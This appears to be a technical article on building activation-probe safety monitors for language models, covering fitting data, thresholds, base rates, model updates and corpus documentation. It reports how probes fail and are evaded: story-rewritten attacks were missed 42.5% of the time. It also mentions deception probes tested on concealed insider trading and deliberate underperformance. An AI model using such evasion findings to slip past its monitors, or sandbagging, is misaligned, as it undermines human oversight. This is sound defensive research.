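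Harmful intent may be spread across several latents, because even SAE probes that did well on familiar prompts needed more than one. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may not be a simple combination of basic concepts, and may depend partly on the values of whoever wrote the labels. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. The web-text dictionary that needed dozens of latents to reconstruct refusal seems to have had a similar problem. Spreading a concept across latents is especially damaging under distribution shift, because different latents may cover different parts of the concept. If one latent responds to "living room" in English and others respond to it in other languages, nothing in English training data would lead a probe to include the others.

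The problem in the answerability study seems to be how latents were selected. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found latents with over 80% accuracy for each one, but these were often not the latents that the search on SQuAD had picked. They concluded that the standard search had missed good latents. However, the celebrity dataset pairs questions about famous actors with the same questions about invented people. A latent for famous names would do well there without representing answerability, so the results could also mean that the concept is spread over several narrower latents.

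Linear probes can also fail by relying on the wrong directions in the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then decomposed the training activations into their top 100 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Probes trained on role-play but restricted to 13 to 15 well-chosen components scored 0.929 and 0.832 on the same two tests. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the original probe gave too much weight to directions that worked only for role-play.

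Yoo and Skapars had used test labels to find those components, which a developer facing a new kind of deception couldn't do. So they had a language model describe each component from the training examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how likely the component was to generalise. A probe using the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78% of the gap, and 0.662 on underperformance, closing 25%. This is close to the original hope for dictionaries, except that the components aren't SAE latents and the selection depends on their descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues gained much less by ranking latents in a similar way, perhaps because they could only remove latents from a set of eight that the usual score had already chosen.

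## Choosing fitting data for a safety monitor

Probes on raw activations have usually matched or beaten dictionaries at recognising unfamiliar harmful prompts, so a team that needs a monitor will normally fit a probe. Most of its remaining decisions are about what text to use. The table lists them as steps, in order. "Tested" means someone has compared results with and without the step, or measured the failure it guards against. "Judgement" means the step follows from known failures, but no published comparison seems to show how much it helps.

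| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the expected traffic | Tested on three concepts |
| 2. List the kinds of conversation to cover | Tested on three concepts, though where one kind ends and another begins is judgement |
| 3. Collect hard negatives | Tested for prompt injection |
| 4. Generate or sample each kind | Tested, with both generated and real text |
| 5. Hold out whole kinds, not random rows | Judgement |
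| 6. Choose the threshold on separate ordinary traffic | Judgement |
| 7. Test on long, multi-turn and tool-using inputs | Tested |
| 8. Refit with new seeds and a second corpus | Tested for lenses; for probes, new seeds tested and a second corpus judgement |

### From traffic to a fitting corpus

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks on users' computers. It handles a million conversations a day, and in about 0.1% of them the user asks for help stealing passwords. The company wants a probe to flag those conversations. This monitor and its results are invented.

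The team first writes a page describing the traffic's languages, typical lengths, available tools, system prompt and chat template. Checkervarty measured how much such a description helps when a language model writes the training data. With 590 conversations, adding a paragraph about the expected traffic to the generation prompt raised AUROC on the instruction concept by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of four generators. The gain was 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes situations and at most 0.03 for harmful replies.

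From the description, the team lists five kinds of conversation:

- direct questions;
- requests to write or change code;
- chats in which the purpose emerges over several turns;
- short tasks that use tools;
- requests that come with very long files.

The list could be divided more finely, for example by counting English and French questions as two kinds, but separating them gains little if a probe trained on one works on the other.

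Each kind of harm needs hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. For password theft, these include a user locked out of their own account, an administrator searching a codebase for exposed passwords, and a trainer writing a fake phishing email for a staff course. Hard negatives should match the harmful examples in length, tools and position in the conversation. In Kale and Vishwanath's work on prompt injection, matched negatives reduced false alarms much more than harmless examples from other points in the conversation did.

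The team then has a language model write a trial set, tagged by kind. It trains a probe on each kind, scores it on the other four, and finds an average transfer AUROC of 0.8. Checkervarty's rule estimates how many mixed samples do the work of one sample of the right kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) = 1 + 2 · 4 · 0.2 = 2.6

In Checkervarty's experiments, the typical half-gain size for a single kind was 7 to 17 samples. Multiplying by 2.6 gives about 18 to 44 samples for the mixture.

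These 18 to 44 samples give only half the improvement. A probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.6 and would eventually reach 0.9 would be at 0.75. Reaching 90% of the improvement takes nine times as many samples, or about 160 to 400, on the simplest version of the learning curve (k = 1). Checkervarty's own results are in line with this. Each doubling of the data stopped adding more than 0.01 at 110 to 170 samples for high-stakes probes, 110 to 350 for most harmful-reply probes, and at least 350 for instruction probes.

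The estimate of R could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and generated conversations tend to make transfer look better than it is. If T were 0.6, R would be 4.2 and the half-gain size would be 29 to 71. The team therefore generates 600 conversations, 120 of each kind. Checkervarty found that the best generator for one concept was not reliably the best for another. Mixing conversations from several generators improved high-stakes probes, made no difference to harmful-reply probes and made instruction probes worse, so the team should compare generators on its own concept.

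After that, real examples are probably a better use of money than more generated ones. When Checkervarty trained on generated conversations of exactly the right kind, AUROC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for real samples of that kind.

### Holding out whole kinds

Testing a probe on a random tenth of the data, the usual way to estimate its accuracy, often gives an overestimate because the held-out rows share authors, templates and layout with the training rows. This happened with the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues.

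The team instead fits five probes, each without one kind of conversation, and scores each probe on the kind it lacks. Suppose a test on random rows gives an AUROC of 0.99, while the five held-out scores are 0.95 for questions, 0.94 for code, 0.90 for multi-turn chats, 0.78 for tool use and 0.74 for long files. Training on the other kinds helps least with tool use and long files, so the team should look for real examples of those first. The team then trains the final probe on all five kinds. The held-out scores give a rough idea of how this probe would do on a sixth kind that the team didn't list.

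Closely related conversations should stay on the same side of any split. Checkervarty, for instance, divided the harmful-reply data by the user's opening message, which kept harmful and harmless replies to the same request together.

Holding out kinds of examples clearly gives a more realistic estimate of a probe's performance. It is less certain to produce a better monitor, because nobody seems to have compared probes chosen with and without held-out kinds on later live traffic.

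### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose the finished probe catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day there are 1,000 harmful conversations, of which it catches 900, and 999,000 harmless ones, of which it flags 9,990. The share of alarms that are real is

900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

If a shift in traffic doubles the false positive rate to 2%, the share of alarms that are real falls to 4.3%. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real.

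An ordinary change in usage could cause such a doubling. Suppose 1% of conversations include very long files, and the probe flags 40% of those when they are harmless but only 0.6% of all other conversations. The overall rate is then about 1%. If long files grow to 3.5% of traffic, the overall rate reaches about 2%, even though neither the probe nor either kind of conversation has changed. A 40% rate for long files is plausible, since one of Google's probes flagged 44% of harmless long inputs.

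The threshold set should therefore be a recent random sample of ordinary traffic with its natural mix of conversation types, even though the fitting corpus has equal numbers of each. It also has to be large. With 10,000 harmless conversations and a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the team would see about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would see only about 10, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

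Ordinary traffic also contains some harmful requests. A random sample of 10,000 would include about 10, and the probe would flag nine. Counting those nine as false alarms would make little difference at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but at 0.1% it would nearly double the apparent rate and lead the team to set the threshold too high. The team can fix this by reading the highest-scoring conversations by hand, which takes little work because there are only a hundred or so.

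When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the false negative rate. For a monitor with a different base rate, those weights imply a different trade-off between individual errors. If p is the share of harmful conversations, a weight of ten treats one missed attack as equal to

(1 − p) / (10p)

false alarms. At p = 0.1%, that is about 100. At p = 0.01%, it is about 1,000. A team should decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more attack and work out the weight from that.

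The company can't have people read all 10,890 alarms a day, but a language model could check them, since they make up only about 1.1% of the traffic. If the model confirmed 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, 855 real and about 500 false alarms would remain, so 63% would be real. This assumes the model classifies the probe's false alarms as accurately as other harmless text, which is optimistic because many of them will be hard negatives.

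### Difficult inputs and repeated fits

Before release, the team should test the probe separately on long, multi-turn and tool-using conversations and report the false positive and false negative rates for each. Training on long inputs multiplied Google's training costs by 22, but testing requires only one pass through the model for each input, so a team that can't afford the training should still run the tests.

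The tests should also include requests disguised in more than one way. Google's rolling-window probe missed 2.4% of attacks wrapped in existing jailbreaks, but 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Rewriting can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so the researchers used a language model to check that the responses to the rewritten prompts were still harmful.

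Small test sets are weak evidence that a probe is reliable. If a probe catches all 50 long attacks in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The team then repeats the fit with, say, five seeds on the original corpus and five on a second corpus of the same five kinds, written by a different language model. Every probe scores the same test conversations. Suppose the miss rate on tool use is between 18% and 22% for the original corpus and between 33% and 37% for the new one. The difference between corpora is larger than the variation between seeds, so a report that gave only the 20% figure would describe only probes fitted on the original corpus. Kramár and colleagues also found that the seed they picked on the threshold set often did much worse on the test set than the best available seed, and they suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap.

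Refitting matters more if the team also uses a lens to investigate alarms. He and colleagues showed that changing the language of the fitting corpus can change a lens's top token, so the team should fit the lens a second time before drawing any conclusion that depends on a particular word. Refitting a probe takes little compute once the activations exist, but refitting a lens for a large model takes a lot. The model card for the *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* reports that fitting on 250 passages took 18.6 hours on two machines with eight H200 processors each, or about 300 processor-hours.

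### Limits on using real traffic

Real conversations raise the plateau, but harmful ones take a long time to find. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 random conversations to find 100 harmful ones. At two minutes each, that is over 3,300 hours. Reviewing only the conversations that an existing monitor flags is much faster, but the new probe would then learn mostly from attacks that the old monitor could already detect. A sensible compromise is to review the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest.

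Experts can supply the harmful examples instead, as they did for Google's probes. Google took the ordinary prompts from its user traffic, with personal data removed.

Removing personal data protects users, but it can also make the harmful and harmless examples differ in ways unrelated to harm. Suppose the harmless examples are real conversations in which a placeholder has replaced every name and address, while the harmful examples come from experts and contain invented names. A probe could then separate the two classes by detecting placeholders. The team should apply the same replacement to both classes and to the threshold set. If the probe will receive unaltered live traffic, the team should also check it on unaltered text, inside a secure environment allowed to hold that text.

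Storage also limits the use of long conversations. If each activation has 4,096 two-byte coordinates, a million-token input takes up about 8 gigabytes per layer, and a thousand such inputs take up about 8 terabytes.

### When the model changes

A probe reads activations, so a model update can degrade it even if the traffic stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The probes were trained to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan made 2,520 comparisons across models, layers, updates and training samples.

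The two main types of update were quantization and fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs fewer resources to run. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | Comparisons where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Comparisons where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
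| Quantization, three types | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information, which may partly explain the difference.

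AUROC understates the problem for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. For high-stakes probes, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

In most cases the updated model still contained the information the probes needed. Probes retrained on its activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The fitting corpus was therefore still usable, and only the activations computed from it were out of date. A team that has kept its texts and labels can run the texts through the new model and refit the probes.

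Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 comparisons, 105 needed no repair, and this method repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, which is a generous standard. But for personal information, where the damage was worst, the repaired probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

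Together, these results support a simple policy:

- After quantization, run a spot check on the saved test set.
- After any fine-tuning, repeat all the tests. If the probe has become worse, try the label-free repair and then refit on the saved corpus if that isn't enough.
- In either case, check the threshold again on ordinary traffic, because a probe can rank conversations as well as before while all its scores have moved.

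The evidence for the policy comes from two small models and single prompts rather than agent sessions. The map in the label-free repair is also fitted on a corpus. A map fitted on short questions might work badly on long tool-using conversations, so it would be prudent to include all five kinds in that corpus.

### Anchored representations

Replacing the model altogether is harder, because activations in two models may have different lengths and their coordinates don't correspond. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Writing h for the activation and a for that of an anchor, the angle is

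arccos( h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖) )

With 300 anchors, each activation becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If an update rotated every activation in the same way, the angles wouldn't change. In the main version of the method, the researchers join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so they don't have to decide which layers of two models correspond.

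The method sometimes helps with new data even when the model stays the same. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the beginning of a solution, whether the model would get a mathematics problem right. When trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.753 and standard probes 0.630. The method did not help on safety data. In transfer between BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, and Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations, anchored probes averaged 0.779 and standard probes 0.783.

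In Bakker and Louizos's safety tests, probes trained on one model and applied to another kept about 85% of their AUROC above chance. They scored 0.864 on BeaverTails and 0.836 on Toxic-chat, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the monitored model. The losses were larger for the share of unsafe replies caught at a 10% false positive rate. In tests on two Qwen models, anchored probes held up better than standard ones after LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning.

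Some probes failed completely when moved to a new model. On MATH, probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.524, close to guessing, while probes trained on that model scored about 0.785. A team that transfers probes still needs a labelled test set from the new model to detect this kind of failure.

The team also has to choose a corpus of anchors. Toxic-chat conversations were farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails prompts were, and AUROC fell to 0.651 when the data changed from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and the model changed too. For the password monitor, this suggests taking anchors from all five kinds of conversation.

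The approach is most attractive when the conversations are private. A vendor could train an anchored probe on its own model and data, then send the probe and the anchor texts to a hospital. The hospital would run those texts through its own model once, then monitor its conversations locally, without sharing them or labelling any for training. It should still label a small sample to check that the transfer worked.

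### The corpora behind public tools

Many teams download dictionaries and lenses instead of fitting them, and so inherit someone else's choice of text. McDougall and colleagues describe the sources for Gemma Scope 2 in general terms. *Qwen-Scope* says only that the training text came from in-house pretraining data. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a post announcing ready-made lenses for 36 models, doesn't name a corpus.

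Knowing what software was used to fit a lens isn't enough to identify the corpus. The documentation for Anthropic's library, *jacobian-lens*, suggests that about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens, but the library includes no text for fitting. Two individually published lenses, the Inkling lens and the *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, have much more complete records of their fitting data.

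| Tool | Fitting corpus | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, base models | Text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data | Not stated |
| Gemma Scope 2, instruction-tuned models | The base dictionaries' text, then Gemma's replies to prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M | Not stated |
| Qwen-Scope | In-house pretraining data, composition not stated | Not stated |
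| Neuronpedia's Jacobian lenses | Not stated | Not stated |
| Inkling lens | WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles | 250 passages of 128 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B lens | A sample of FineWeb, a web corpus | 1,000 passages of up to 128 tokens |

None of the stated corpora consists of agent transcripts. Du and colleagues, who used Neuronpedia's lenses on such transcripts, point out that the downloaded file fixes the layers, the included token positions and the averaging method. A reader trying to tell whether a surprising word came from the agent's activations or from the lens's corpus would have no description of the corpus to start from.

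A team that fits its own monitor can spare later users this problem by recording:

- the name, version and split of each dataset, or the product and dates for live traffic;
- the number and length of texts, and whether the team cut them or joined them together;
- the chat template, and any token positions left out;
- the model version, layers and numerical precision;
- who or what wrote the generated text, with the exact prompts;
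- how the team assigned and checked labels;
- how it removed personal data, and from which classes;
- the random seeds;
- the same details for the threshold set.

The record should include token positions, which are easy to forget. The Qwen3-8B lens left out the first 16 positions of each passage, so anyone who refitted it on different text without doing the same would change both the text and the positions. For labels, the record should include how often the labellers agreed. For its evaluation sets of harmful replies and instructions, Checkervarty kept only examples on which two language-model judges agreed, and people checked 30% to 40% of these by hand.

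Publishing repeated fits also helps. The Inkling release includes two lenses fitted on separate halves of the passages, so anyone can apply both to an activation and see whether they give the same word. McDougall and colleagues released some of their dictionaries in versions with different random seeds, which allows the same check on a latent. Neither release includes a fit on a second corpus, so users would have to make that comparison themselves.
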